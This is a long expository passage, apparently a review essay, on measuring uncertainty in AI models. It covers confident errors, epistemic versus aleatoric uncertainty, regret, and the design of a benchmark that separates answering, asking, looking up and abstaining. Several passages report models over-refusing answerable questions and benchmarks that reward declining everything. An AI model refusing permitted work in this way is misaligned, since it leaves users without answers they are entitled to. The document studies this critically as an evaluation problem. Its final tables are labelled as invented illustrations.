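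*HACK* measured how well different methods detect confident errors, those a model makes with high certainty. Methods based on certainty did well on errors in general but much worse on these, which was almost inevitable because the confident errors had been selected using certainty measures. A probe of the model's internal states did only slightly worse on confident errors than on others. With the share of confident errors in its training data increased to 65%, the probe improved on existing methods by 1% to 5%.

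Kim and colleagues also found that, among uncertainty-based methods, those that read internal states were the best at detecting persistent errors and those based on what the model writes were the worst. The comparison includes four methods of the first type and two of the second, with one method counted in both groups.

Both results suggest that some confident errors can be detected, but neither shows this for falsehoods the model has learned. The *HACK* probe was trained on errors about facts the model knew, where the correct answer was available to conflict with the wrong one. A model that has learned that Blanc voiced the snake may have no such conflict.

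A decisive experiment would use only answers that are confident by all three measures, meaning that the samples agree, the stated probability is high and the wording contains no doubt. Spread and wording would then not help identify the wrong answers. The evaluator would pair each wrong answer with a correct one on an equally obscure topic and test the scores on topics absent from their training data. Results would be reported separately for errors about known facts, falsehoods specific to one model and falsehoods shared with other models.

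The signal is usable only if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 50 of 1,000 confident answers are wrong and a detector catches 25 of them. If it also flags 10% of the correct answers, that adds 95 false alarms, and only about one flag in five marks an error. If it flags 1% of them, there are about ten false alarms, and most flags are right. A probe that caught half of the shared falsehoods with a 1% false-alarm rate, on new topics and in several models, would show that even these errors leave a usable signal. If well-trained probes caught errors about known facts but did no better than chance on shared falsehoods, software would have to check answers against an outside source to find those falsehoods.

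## Is there one epistemic uncertainty to measure?

Researchers disagree about whether epistemic uncertainty is a single quantity. A model that has learned a false fact lacks knowledge, so a probe that caught such errors might seem to measure it. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a Bayesian view in which a learner spreads its belief over many hypotheses, and the more thinly it spreads that belief, the higher its epistemic uncertainty. If that view is right, a good estimate should do well on any sensible test, such as recognising unfamiliar inputs or choosing which examples to label next.

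Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" can't cover everything researchers want to measure. "Epistemic" has meant the spread of a model's parameters, the information about them that one more label would provide, and the amount by which predictions would sharpen after unlimited data. The paper instead starts from a decision and its loss, and defines a model's uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve under the model's own beliefs. This is the variance when the task is to guess a number under squared error, and the entropy when it is to report probabilities under log loss. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to the choice of uncertainty score, and selects the measure that leads to the lowest expected loss on the task.

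A model's expected loss under its own predictions can differ from the loss it incurs. If a model is certain that the answer is Mel Blanc, its expected loss is zero, even if that answer is wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues treat checks against the truth as separate from uncertainty, while *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) includes them in the risk as a bias term.

### Risk and regret

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compares uncertainty scores with regret, the part of a predictor's expected loss that the best possible predictor would avoid. The total risk on an input is A + E, where A is the best predictor's expected loss and E is the regret.

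In their example, a classifier labels two photographs. The first could equally well show a cat or a dog, and the second clearly shows a cat. The losses are log losses in nats.

| | Ambiguous photograph | Clear photograph |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of "cat" | 0.50 | 1 |
| Classifier's probability of "cat" | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Unavoidable loss, A | 0.69 | 0 |
| Regret, E | 0 | 0.60 |
| Risk, A + E | 0.69 | 0.60 |

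The ambiguous photograph has the higher risk and the lower regret. A system that abstains to reduce its losses should reject the ambiguous photograph first. A system that can send one photograph to a better classifier should send the clear one, because no classifier can do better than 50% on the ambiguous one.

Regret also depends on the loss. If the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 and the classifier reports 0.55, its regret is 0.29 under log loss and 0.245 under the Brier loss, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. If only the chosen label counts, the regret is zero, because the classifier still chooses "cat".

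### An ideal score for each task

For abstention, the ideal score is the total risk, as in Chow's rule. For avoiding regret, it is E alone.

To test whether a score detects unfamiliar inputs, an evaluator mixes ordinary test images with images from another source and checks whether the images from the other source score higher. The ideal score is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an image is under the unfamiliar source than under the ordinary one. This ratio doesn't depend on the correct labels, so an image can be unfamiliar and still easy to classify.

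The best single input to label for further training is the one whose label would most reduce the retrained model's expected loss over all inputs. High regret on one input doesn't guarantee a large reduction. A model may be badly wrong about the cast of an obscure film, but learning that cast might not help it answer any other question.

Paplhám and colleagues calculated these scores exactly for an artificial problem with one input variable. They used each score to select a fifth of the inputs to reject or label. The selections for abstention and regret shared about 41% of their inputs, but the selection for abstention shared almost no inputs with the selections for the other tasks.

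They also consider an operator who wants to answer as many inputs as possible while keeping both the average risk and the average regret of the answers below set limits. Apart from ties, the best rule is to reject inputs for which the following score is above a threshold:

(1 − λ)A + λE, with λ between 1/2 and 1

Every answer adds A + E to the risk and E to the regret. E never gets less weight than A because it counts towards the limits on both risk and regret, while the unavoidable loss A counts only towards the limit on risk. At λ = 1/2 the rule is ordinary abstention, and at λ = 1 it depends only on regret. For the two photographs, the order of rejection changes at λ = 0.54, so a small extra weight on regret is enough for the clear photograph to be rejected first.

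### Fourteen methods on images

To find out whether the differences matter in practice, Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty, including ensembles and networks that output a distribution over possible probabilities. They used images that had each been labelled by several people, and took the shares of annotators choosing each label as a stand-in for the true probabilities. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. The DCIC collection has eight datasets, with subjects such as plankton and tree species, and APPA-REAL has people's guesses of age from photographs of faces.

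For the regret test, they rejected the images with the highest scores first and tracked the average regret of the rest. They then ranked the methods on each task and calculated how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Agreement with the regret ranking | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
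| Detecting unfamiliar images, similar source | 0.18 | not tested | 0.64 |
| Detecting unfamiliar images, very different source | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Choosing new training labels | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |

The DCIC medians exclude three datasets where the regret ranking changed too much between training runs. On CIFAR-10H, regret rankings from different runs agreed at 0.93, so random variation in training doesn't explain the low figures. But fourteen methods are a small sample. If they were drawn at random from all possible methods, a correlation of 0.18 would be compatible with a true value between about −0.4 and 0.66.

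A method's rank can depend heavily on the test. On CIFAR-10H, an ensemble of five networks ranked first at detecting unfamiliar images from a similar source and at choosing labels, but eighth on regret. SWAG, which samples variants of one network from snapshots of its training, ranked second on regret but 11th at detecting the same unfamiliar images. Regret rankings under different losses also agreed poorly, with correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44.

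A further experiment used the true regret to choose training labels. On the DCIC datasets, this worked about as well as random choice, or worse. It beat random choice on APPA-REAL, but on both collections ordinary scores, such as the entropy of the network's prediction, were generally better for choosing labels. Even a perfect estimate of regret could therefore do poorly in a test based on choosing labels.

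The high agreement between regret and abstention comes from the data. On CIFAR-10H, risk and regret put the images in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.99, so a score that ranks one well also ranks the other well. On Treeversity#6, one of the tree datasets, the agreement between the method rankings for the two tasks was 0.98 when each training image had a single label, but only 0.25 when the networks learned from the full distribution of annotators' labels. These networks had learned much of the ambiguity, so regret made up only 23% of their risk, compared with 59% for the networks trained on single labels.

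These regrets are only as accurate as the human labels. If tired annotators mislabel a clear photograph, the calculation counts their mistakes as real ambiguity and penalises a network whose predictions don't reflect them.

### What carries over to language models

Paplhám and colleagues tested only image models, but their ideal scores and proof apply to any predictor with a defined loss and true answer probabilities. For a clear question with one correct answer, A is zero and risk equals regret. Trivia questions therefore can't separate abstention from regret under the same loss, however many a test includes.

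When questions have several valid answers, a model's chance of answering wrongly and its log-loss regret need not rise together. That may be why, on questions from MAQA, semantic entropy helped Goloburda and colleagues predict wrong answers but did little to rank questions by the divergence that Tomov and colleagues measured, which estimates log-loss regret.

The image experiments don't show which methods would work best on each task with language models. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so fifty annotators can give a reasonable estimate of each label's probability. An open-ended question has no such list, and annotators who answer a factual question reveal what they believe, which may be false. The four tasks also leave out searching for a fact and asking the user what they meant, both of which are useful and possible for software with a language model.

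### Why the two estimates rise and fall together

Many methods produce separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested whether the two estimates differ. They took twelve methods that give a range of predictions for each image and split the total entropy into the average entropy of the individual predictions (aleatoric) and the disagreement between them (epistemic). The two parts had rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet, and of at least 0.93 on CIFAR-10 for eleven of the twelve methods. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that the two estimates measure the same thing in practice.

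Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities may be correlated too, for instance when a classifier makes most of its avoidable errors on ambiguous images. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between unavoidable loss and regret was 0.87 under log loss but 0.22 under a loss that counted only whether the label was right or wrong. Accurate estimates of the two could therefore be highly correlated in one test and not in another.

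Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They noted that ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet's training data, so models should also know less about them. They estimated that the resulting unavoidable correlation between ambiguity and lack of knowledge is at most 0.45. But they calculated this by comparing the disagreement among human labels with the models' own estimates of epistemic uncertainty, so the true correlation could be higher if those estimates are poor. Calculating regret from ImageNet's repeated labels would test the figure directly.

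They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the output of an ordinary classifier and the score from a detector trained to recognise corrupted images. This shows that two scores can differ, but not that the detector measures regret, since a score unrelated to regret could also have a low correlation with the classifier's output.

A low correlation isn't a reliable sign of quality either. In the CIFAR-10H results, the method whose two estimates correlated at 0.999 came closest to the ideal trade-offs between risk and regret. Another method's estimates correlated at −0.625, and its epistemic estimate ranked regret worse than chance.

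The reply weakens the argument from correlation, but it doesn't show that current methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues tested this on two DCIC datasets where risk and regret rank the images clearly differently. If a method's two estimates contained different information, a weighted sum of them should have done much better than either estimate alone or their unweighted sum. For the median method, the best weighted sum came only 4% closer to the ideal on one dataset and 9% closer on the other.

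### Ignorance or conflict

Researchers also dispute the formula itself. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, apply it to a learner that knows nothing about how often an event happens and treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The learner's averaged prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The formula counts 0.72 bits of this as aleatoric and only 0.28 as epistemic, although all the learner's uncertainty seems to come from ignorance.

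A second learner knows that the event is either certain or impossible, but not which. Its averaged prediction is also 50%, and the formula counts the whole bit of uncertainty as epistemic. This learner knows more than the first but gets a higher epistemic score. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the formula measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

The figure of 0.28 is still correct as a measure of regret. Paplhám and colleagues point out that, for a Bayesian model, the formula gives the expected log-loss regret under the model's own beliefs. If the first learner discovered that the true probability is 40%, changing its forecast from 50% would reduce its expected log loss by only 0.03 bits. Averaged over all possible probabilities, the reduction is 0.28 bits. The second learner would reduce its loss by a whole bit if it discovered which case is true. Whether the formula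 is wrong here depends on whether "epistemic uncertainty" means a lack of knowledge or the loss that knowledge would prevent.

Wimmer and colleagues also object to calculating total uncertainty by adding the aleatoric and epistemic parts. If complete ignorance should put both total and epistemic uncertainty at the same maximum, the aleatoric part must be zero, even if the event really is random.

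Their experiments show a problem that changing the definition wouldn't fix. They trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data. The ambiguity of the images stayed the same, but in three of four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training data grew. The formula had counted some of the models' ignorance as noise in the images. A user who saw a high aleatoric estimate might wrongly conclude that more training data wouldn't help.

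### Where an unclear question belongs

The choice of definition matters most for unclear questions. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* argues that epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that an available experiment would reduce, such as a clarification from the user, a retrieved document or a set of solved examples in the prompt. When the experiment is a clarification, the reducible part is the between-versions quantity that *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* calls aleatoric. The newer paper objects to that name but not to the calculation.

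The argument for the broader definition is that developers who label ambiguity "irreducible" may build software that abstains when it could ask for clarification. But the broader definition gives a missing fact and an unclear question the same label, and software still has to distinguish them before choosing what to do. The paper proposes measuring them separately, by varying the clarifications to measure ambiguity and the model's parameters to measure missing knowledge.

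Under this definition, ambiguity also depends on the model. The question about the snake isn't ambiguous for a model that knows only the 2016 film, even though a user who meant the 1967 film gets the wrong actor. Goloburda and colleagues use one set of "unclear" labels for every model, which an evaluator who accepts this definition can't do.

Suppose users mean the 1967 and 2016 films equally often, and a prediction gives Holloway and Johansson 50% each. Its entropy is 0.69 nats, which each definition classifies differently.

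| What counts as epistemic | How the 0.69 is classified |
|---|---|
| Regret, with the wording fixed | Aleatoric, because no predictor could do better from the same words |
| Uncertainty that clarification would remove, for a model that knows both casts | Epistemic, because naming the film removes it |
| Disagreement among models that each give both actors 50% | Aleatoric, because the models agree |
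| Disagreement among models, half certain of Holloway and half of Johansson | Epistemic, because the models conflict |

The choice of loss can also change the result. If the evaluator accepts either actor, the expected loss is zero and there is no uncertainty to classify. If an answer must match the user's intended film, a model that always says Johansson is wrong half the time. Its regret is still zero, because no other fixed answer would do better. Under log loss, the same model's regret is infinite because it gives Holloway zero probability.

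### What evidence could settle

No experiment can show whether uncertainty due to a missing film title is really epistemic, or whether a completely ignorant learner should get the highest score. Researchers can only state what they hold fixed and which loss they use. The ideal scores follow mathematically from those choices and differ from task to task.

A single score could still come close to several of these ideals in practice. For image models, evidence already weighs against using tests of detecting unfamiliar inputs or choosing training labels as a substitute for measuring regret. For language models, evaluators would need questions that have reliable answer probabilities and on which risk and regret differ, and they would have to run every test on the same answers. If the same method performed best at abstaining, ranking regret, and deciding when to search or ask, developers could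 use one number for all of these tasks. If different methods performed best on different tasks, by more than the variation between repeated runs, a method's success at abstention wouldn't justify using it to decide when to search.

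## A test design that would decide between the views

To find out what an uncertainty score detects, an evaluator needs wrong answers whose causes are known. The evaluator can build the cause into the question, for example by removing a detail needed to answer it. Two published tests do this, but most collect the answers first and look for causes afterwards. A test that could decide between the three views would combine the two published methods with several untried additions.

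### Fixing the cause in advance

Chandu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certainly Uncertain*, built pairs of images by using software to erase the object a question was about and fill the gap with background. The question can be answered from the original photograph but not from the altered one, and its wording is the same for both, so a model can't use the wording to tell them apart. The editing might leave visible traces, so the researchers also tried erasing random objects that didn't affect the answer, and performance hardly changed. One of them then checked about 6,000 automatically produced test items and threw out roughly 1,200 as invalid.

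The dataset's other kinds of question, such as ambiguous ones, came from a weaker method. GPT-4 wrote one answerable and one unanswerable question about the same image description, so a model might tell the two apart by their wording.

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, fixed four categories of 750 questions each before collecting any responses. The categories cover invented entities, events after the models' training data ended, obscure facts, and documents with one value blacked out. Across 14 models, 23.6% of the responses to questions about obscure facts were correct and unhedged, so an evaluator has to measure what each model knows rather than assume that it doesn't know obscure facts.

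The researchers had a better control for the documents because they could put the missing value back. In 3,624 pairs, the models declined or hedged 96.6% of the time when the value was missing and answered correctly 99.2% of the time when it was there. They did both in 95.8% of pairs, so they weren't refusing everything. The other three categories had no such control, and Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that caution there could be general over-refusal.

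### Crossing the conditions

In the proposed test, the evaluator controls whether each question is clear and whether it has one or several valid answers.

| | One answer | Several valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Who voiced the snake in Disney's 1967 film of The Jungle Book? | Name an actor who voiced an animal in Disney's 1967 film of The Jungle Book. |
| Unclear | Who voiced the snake in Disney's feature film of The Jungle Book? | Name an actor who voiced an animal in Disney's feature film of The Jungle Book. |

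Goloburda and colleagues' matched triplets already include three of these four types. The proposed test adds the fourth and splits each type by whether the model knows the answer, giving eight cells.

Unclear questions use the marking rule described earlier, which gives each copy one intended meaning. A survey can measure how often people intend each meaning, and those shares also serve as the reference distribution that the second view requires.

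When a question about a film's cast could refer to either of two films, a model may know the cast of only one. Tang and colleagues tested a prompt that tells the model to answer in this case, on the grounds that it couldn't reliably give a different answer for the other film. These questions fit neither the known nor the unknown cells, so they need a separate group.

The design also needs clear questions that are easy to misread, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film in which Bruce Reitherman voiced Mowgli?" Before the test, the evaluator writes down the answer that a misreading would produce, here "Reitherman". If a model answers "Holloway" to the plain question and "Reitherman" to this one, it has probably misread the second question. If it gives any other wrong answer to the second question, the cause is unclear.

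The main cells should use real facts because invented entities, though a simpler way to guarantee ignorance, may make the test too easy. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that one small model's confidence in its answers identified questions about invented countries with an AUROC of 0.90 but did no better than chance on real questions with false premises. However, *PhantomBench (2026)* reports that models' behaviour on non-existent concepts is a reliable guide to their behaviour on rare real ones.

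### Keeping the questions comparable

A question's wording can reveal its category. Wagner used SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, to test probes of models' internal states. The probes detected unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, but a simple classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87. Wagner then used CREPE, in which all the questions come from the same Reddit forum and some rest on a false premise. The word classifier's AUROC fell to 0.59 and the probes' to between 0.69 and 0.73. Much of the success on SelfAware therefore reflected differences in wording between the two groups of questions.

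An evaluator should run the same word classifier on every pair of cells and rewrite the questions if the classifier scores clearly above 0.50. The two snake questions in the table have the same length, but the classifier could still use "1967" to identify the first as clear. To prevent this, some unclear questions should include a year that doesn't make them clear, such as 1894, when Kipling published the book, and some clear questions should use a detail other than a date.

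To check clarity, two people who don't know a question's category should independently list every meaning they see and every answer they would accept. Complete lists also make the grader less likely to reject a valid answer. If the lists differ from the evaluator's, the evaluator should edit or remove the question.

Models may have memorised the answers to old test questions. New wordings of established facts reduce this risk for the known cells, and recent events can supply questions for many of the unknown cells. The evaluator should also keep most questions private and compare results on the public and private parts. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual recall test from Artificial Analysis, passes this check. At its launch in October 2026, the scores of 86 models on its public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

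Graders should not see the uncertainty scores, because a low score might make them more willing to accept a doubtful answer. Their labels should also be checked against human labels. In a study by Şenol and colleagues, two people sorted 560 responses into four types without knowing which model had written each one, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.913. The automatic rules used for the full results agreed less well with the final human labels, with a kappa of only 0.414. This rose to 0.667 when the rules only had to separate cautious responses from definite answers.

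### Why knowledge and uncertainty need separate samples

To find out whether a model knows a fact, the evaluator asks a clear question in several wordings. One right answer can be luck, so the right answer must come up much more often than plausible wrong ones. Facts between "known" and "unknown" should stay in the report as a middle group, because leaving them out makes the score look better than it is.

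If facts are labeled "known" by sampling the model's answers, the uncertainty score must come from new samples. Suppose that, on every question, a model gives the right answer 70% of the time and never repeats a wrong answer. No score should separate these questions, because the model is in the same state on all of them. If an evaluator draws ten samples for each question, labels the fact "known" when at least eight are right, and calculates semantic entropy from the same ten, the entropy will still separate the "known" facts from the rest, because both it and the label depend on how many of the ten answers are right.

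By chance, 38% of the questions get the label "known". Eight right answers and two different wrong ones have an entropy of 0.64, while seven right answers and three different wrong ones have an entropy of 0.94. Every "known" question therefore has a lower entropy than every "unknown" one, and the AUROC for telling them apart is 1.00. Computing the entropy from fresh samples would give an AUROC of 0.50.

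The graded answer must also be separate from the ten samples used to compute semantic entropy. If the evaluator grades one of those samples at random, semantic entropy predicts errors in this example with an AUROC of 0.69. A result this good can come entirely from reusing the sample, because a right answer enlarges the main group and a wrong one adds to the spread.

### Checking that each manipulation worked

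A question belongs in the unclear, known cell only if clarifying it restores accuracy. If two meanings are equally common, accuracy should rise from about 50% to roughly the level of the clear, known cell. Likewise, supplying the missing fact should restore accuracy in the clear, unknown cell. Şenol and colleagues published such a check, in which they restored documents.

Each cell also needs a repair that shouldn't work. For an unclear question, this could be adding the 1894 date, which makes the question longer without settling which film the user means. Chandu and colleagues used a similar control when they erased objects that didn't matter. If accuracy still rises, the extra text is helping in some way other than clarifying the question. For questions that are easy to misread, restating the task should restore accuracy, while supplying the cast list should help much less.

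The evaluator should judge these checks on whole cells, using samples not used elsewhere in the test. Removing individual questions where a repair failed would leave only the cases that fit the expected cause.

### What to report for each cell

The report should give accuracy, calibration and AUROC for every cell. Calibration should cover only questions that the model answered. Şenol and colleagues told models to report a confidence of 0 after each refusal. Compliance ranged from 6.9% to 79.6% across models, so the nonzero figures may have expressed confidence in the decision to refuse.

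AUROC within a cell can be uninformative. A model that gets 95% of known facts right makes only ten errors in 200 questions, too few for a precise estimate. In the unclear cell, suppose each question has two equally common meanings and the model always answers the same one correctly. Its answer is then right for half the copies of the question and wrong for the other half, but the uncertainty score is the same for all of them. AUROC is therefore exactly 0.50 for any score calculated from the question and the model's outputs.

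The evaluator should therefore also compare each cell's errors with correct answers from the cell of clear questions that have one answer, which the model knows. Wagner similarly compared right answers, wrong answers and unanswerable questions. Classifiers trained on answer confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84 in five models. They separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67.

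The number of answers determines how small a difference the test can detect. For an AUROC of A, with n correct and n wrong answers, a standard approximation gives

variance = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] / n²

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). With A = 0.70 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.037 and the 95% interval is about ±0.07. An interval of ±0.05 takes about 210 answers of each kind. With 180 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, the interval is ±0.13, although the total is still 200.

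Two independent cells with intervals of ±0.07 must differ by about 0.10 before the difference is clear. Different versions of a question about the same fact aren't independent, so the evaluator should calculate intervals by resampling whole facts.

### Scoring that makes abstention worthwhile

Under ordinary marking, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get zero points, so a model should always guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

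p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. This is Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 1 − t. The penalty for an error is 1 at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.9. At t = 0.75 it is 3, although the paper lists it as 2.

Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the confidence threshold, t, because no model is likely to do best at every threshold without being told which one applies. An evaluator can then vary t and check whether the model abstains more when t is higher. *Why RAGs Hallucinate (2026)* uses a penalty of 4 for wrong answers, equivalent to t = 0.8, but doesn't tell the systems about it, so it measures how they abstain by default.

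Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set the penalty at 1. They tell models in the prompt that abstaining is better than answering wrongly, but give no threshold. In a copy of the updated results from November 2026, Artificial Analysis puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54 points out of 100, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Fable has the highest accuracy, 68%, and its score implies that it answers about 22% of questions wrongly. Carbon's published figures imply an accuracy of about 59% and an error rate of about 5%. Fable would score higher with no penalty for errors, but with a penalty of 9, the same answers would give Carbon about 18 points and Fable about −130. Fable might abstain more if the prompt stated that penalty, but the published scores can't show whether it would.

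A penalty alone doesn't prevent a model from doing well by refusing too much. In the original version of AA-Omniscience, a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth of 36. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports (2026)*, adding an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt made 13 models decline 272 more answerable questions. Their earlier answers to those questions had an average F1 score of 0.701, against 0.745 for the questions they still answered, so the new refusals did little to screen out weaker answers. Some tests with paired questions guard against excessive refusal by using "dual accuracy", which *Dr. No (2026)* reports for images. A model gets credit only if it answers the solvable question and declines the unsolvable one paired with it.

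Most abstention tests also group actions that a test of the third view must separate. *AbstentionBench (2025)* covers six reasons a question may be unanswerable, including false premises and missing context. Its rubric counts a response to an ambiguous question as abstention if it acknowledges the ambiguity or answers each meaning. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully (2026)* used 8,220 AbstentionBench prompts, 44.7% of them unanswerable, and counted a literal "I don't know" as abstaining. A model can therefore score well without asking what the user meant.

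The proposed test lets the model answer, ask, look up or abstain. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer? (2026)* treats asking as ideal when a direct answer would be wrong, the user can answer the clarifying question, the model couldn't succeed without the reply, and the model knows the answer to the clarified question. The unclear, known cell is meant to meet all four conditions, with a simulated user who supplies the intended meaning.

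The test should deduct a small amount, such as 0.1 points, each time the model asks for clarification or looks something up. At t = 0.75, if a question has two equally common meanings, answering without asking has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. Asking first and then answering correctly scores 0.9. If the model instead lacks the fact, asking only loses 0.1 points, while a search that finds the fact 90% of the time has an expected score of 0.8 if the model abstains when the search fails.

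### A worked example

The results below are invented. A model answers 200 questions in each of five cells, and the evaluator calls its semantic entropy "high" when it exceeds a fixed threshold. The last column compares each cell's errors with the 190 correct answers in the first row.

| Cell | Correct | Mean stated confidence | High scores, correct answers | High scores, wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
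| Clear, one answer, known | 190 | 0.92 | 19 of 190 | 4 of 10 | Too few errors |
| Clear, one answer, unknown | 20 | 0.60 | 18 of 20 | 162 of 180 | 0.90 |
| Clear, several answers, known | 190 | 0.90 | 133 of 190 | 7 of 10 | Too few errors |
| Unclear, one answer per meaning, known | 100 | 0.90 | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.55 |
| Clear but easy to misread, known | 120 | 0.92 | 12 of 120 | 8 of 80 | 0.50 |

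A trivia test made up of the first two rows would give an AUROC of 0.85, while pooling all five rows gives 0.60. Neither figure shows that the score detects missing facts well but doesn't detect misreadings at all. In the third row, the score is also poor at distinguishing errors caused by missing facts from correct answers to questions with several valid answers (AUROC 0.60), because 70% of those correct answers also have high scores.

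Calibration is misleading when pooled too. Average confidence is 0.85 and accuracy is 0.62, but on the first row the model is slightly underconfident.

In a second run, the model chooses among the four actions. Extra questions come with a note that a search found nothing, so that abstaining is sometimes the best choice.

| True state | Best action | Answer | Ask | Look up | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
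| Clear, one answer, known | Answer | 180 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Clear, one answer, unknown | Look up | 60 | 10 | 110 | 20 |
| Clear, several answers, known | Answer | 150 | 30 | 16 | 4 |
| Unclear, known | Ask | 150 | 40 | 6 | 4 |
| Clear but easy to misread, known | Answer | 186 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Unknown, and a search found nothing | Abstain | 90 | 20 | 30 | 60 |

The model looks up more than half of the missing facts, but it asks about only 20% of the unclear questions. It also asks about 15% of the clear questions with several answers, and with 200 questions in each row, chance could explain the difference between those two rates. This is why it matters to read down each column. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty (2025)* reports that weaker models tend to treat whatever confuses them as ambiguous. Such a model would do well on the unclear row and badly on the rest.

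Misreading hardly shows in the action table. Answering was the best action on the questions that are easy to misread, and the model answered 186 of them, but the first table shows that it gets 40% of them wrong.

### What each view predicts

To compare the views, the evaluator tests several uncertainty scores. For each score, the evaluator trains software on half of the facts to choose when to answer, ask, look something up or abstain, then counts the points the software earns on the other half.

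If it is enough to test how well a score predicts correctness, the score with the highest pooled AUROC should also earn the most points. It would be evidence against this view if a score with a lower pooled AUROC earned clearly more. If that happened only when the system could ask questions or look things up, the view would still hold for systems that can only answer or abstain.

If the second view is right, exact answer probabilities will improve decisions more than the labels "clear" and "unclear" can. At t = 0.75 and a 0.1-point deduction for asking, a model that knows both casts should answer without asking only if more than 97.5% of users have the same film in mind. The test should therefore include some unclear questions where that share is above 97.5% and some where it is below. If scores chosen for how well they track divergence from the surveyed shares earned no more points than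 scores chosen using the two labels, the extra work of estimating probabilities would be hard to justify. This comparison can't cover questions with several valid answers, because a user who accepts any of them doesn't need the model to match a particular distribution.

If the third view is right, results for each cause should predict which score is best for deciding when to search and which for deciding when to ask. The view would be less plausible if these results were no better than the pooled AUROC for choosing scores, or if clarifying a question and supplying a fact corrected the same errors even after checks for leaked answers.

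Wagner's results give some early evidence on this. Wagner limited how often a model could answer unanswerable questions and how often it could answer wrongly. With one confidence threshold, Llama 3.1 8B could keep 31% of its correct answers within both limits. With separate thresholds for confidence and answerability, it could keep 75%, which favours separating the causes. But a classifier that merged the two signals kept 81%, which suggests that a good enough error predictor may not need to report them separately. These figures come from SelfAware, where a question's wording largely reveals whether it is answerable, and the model could only answer or abstain.
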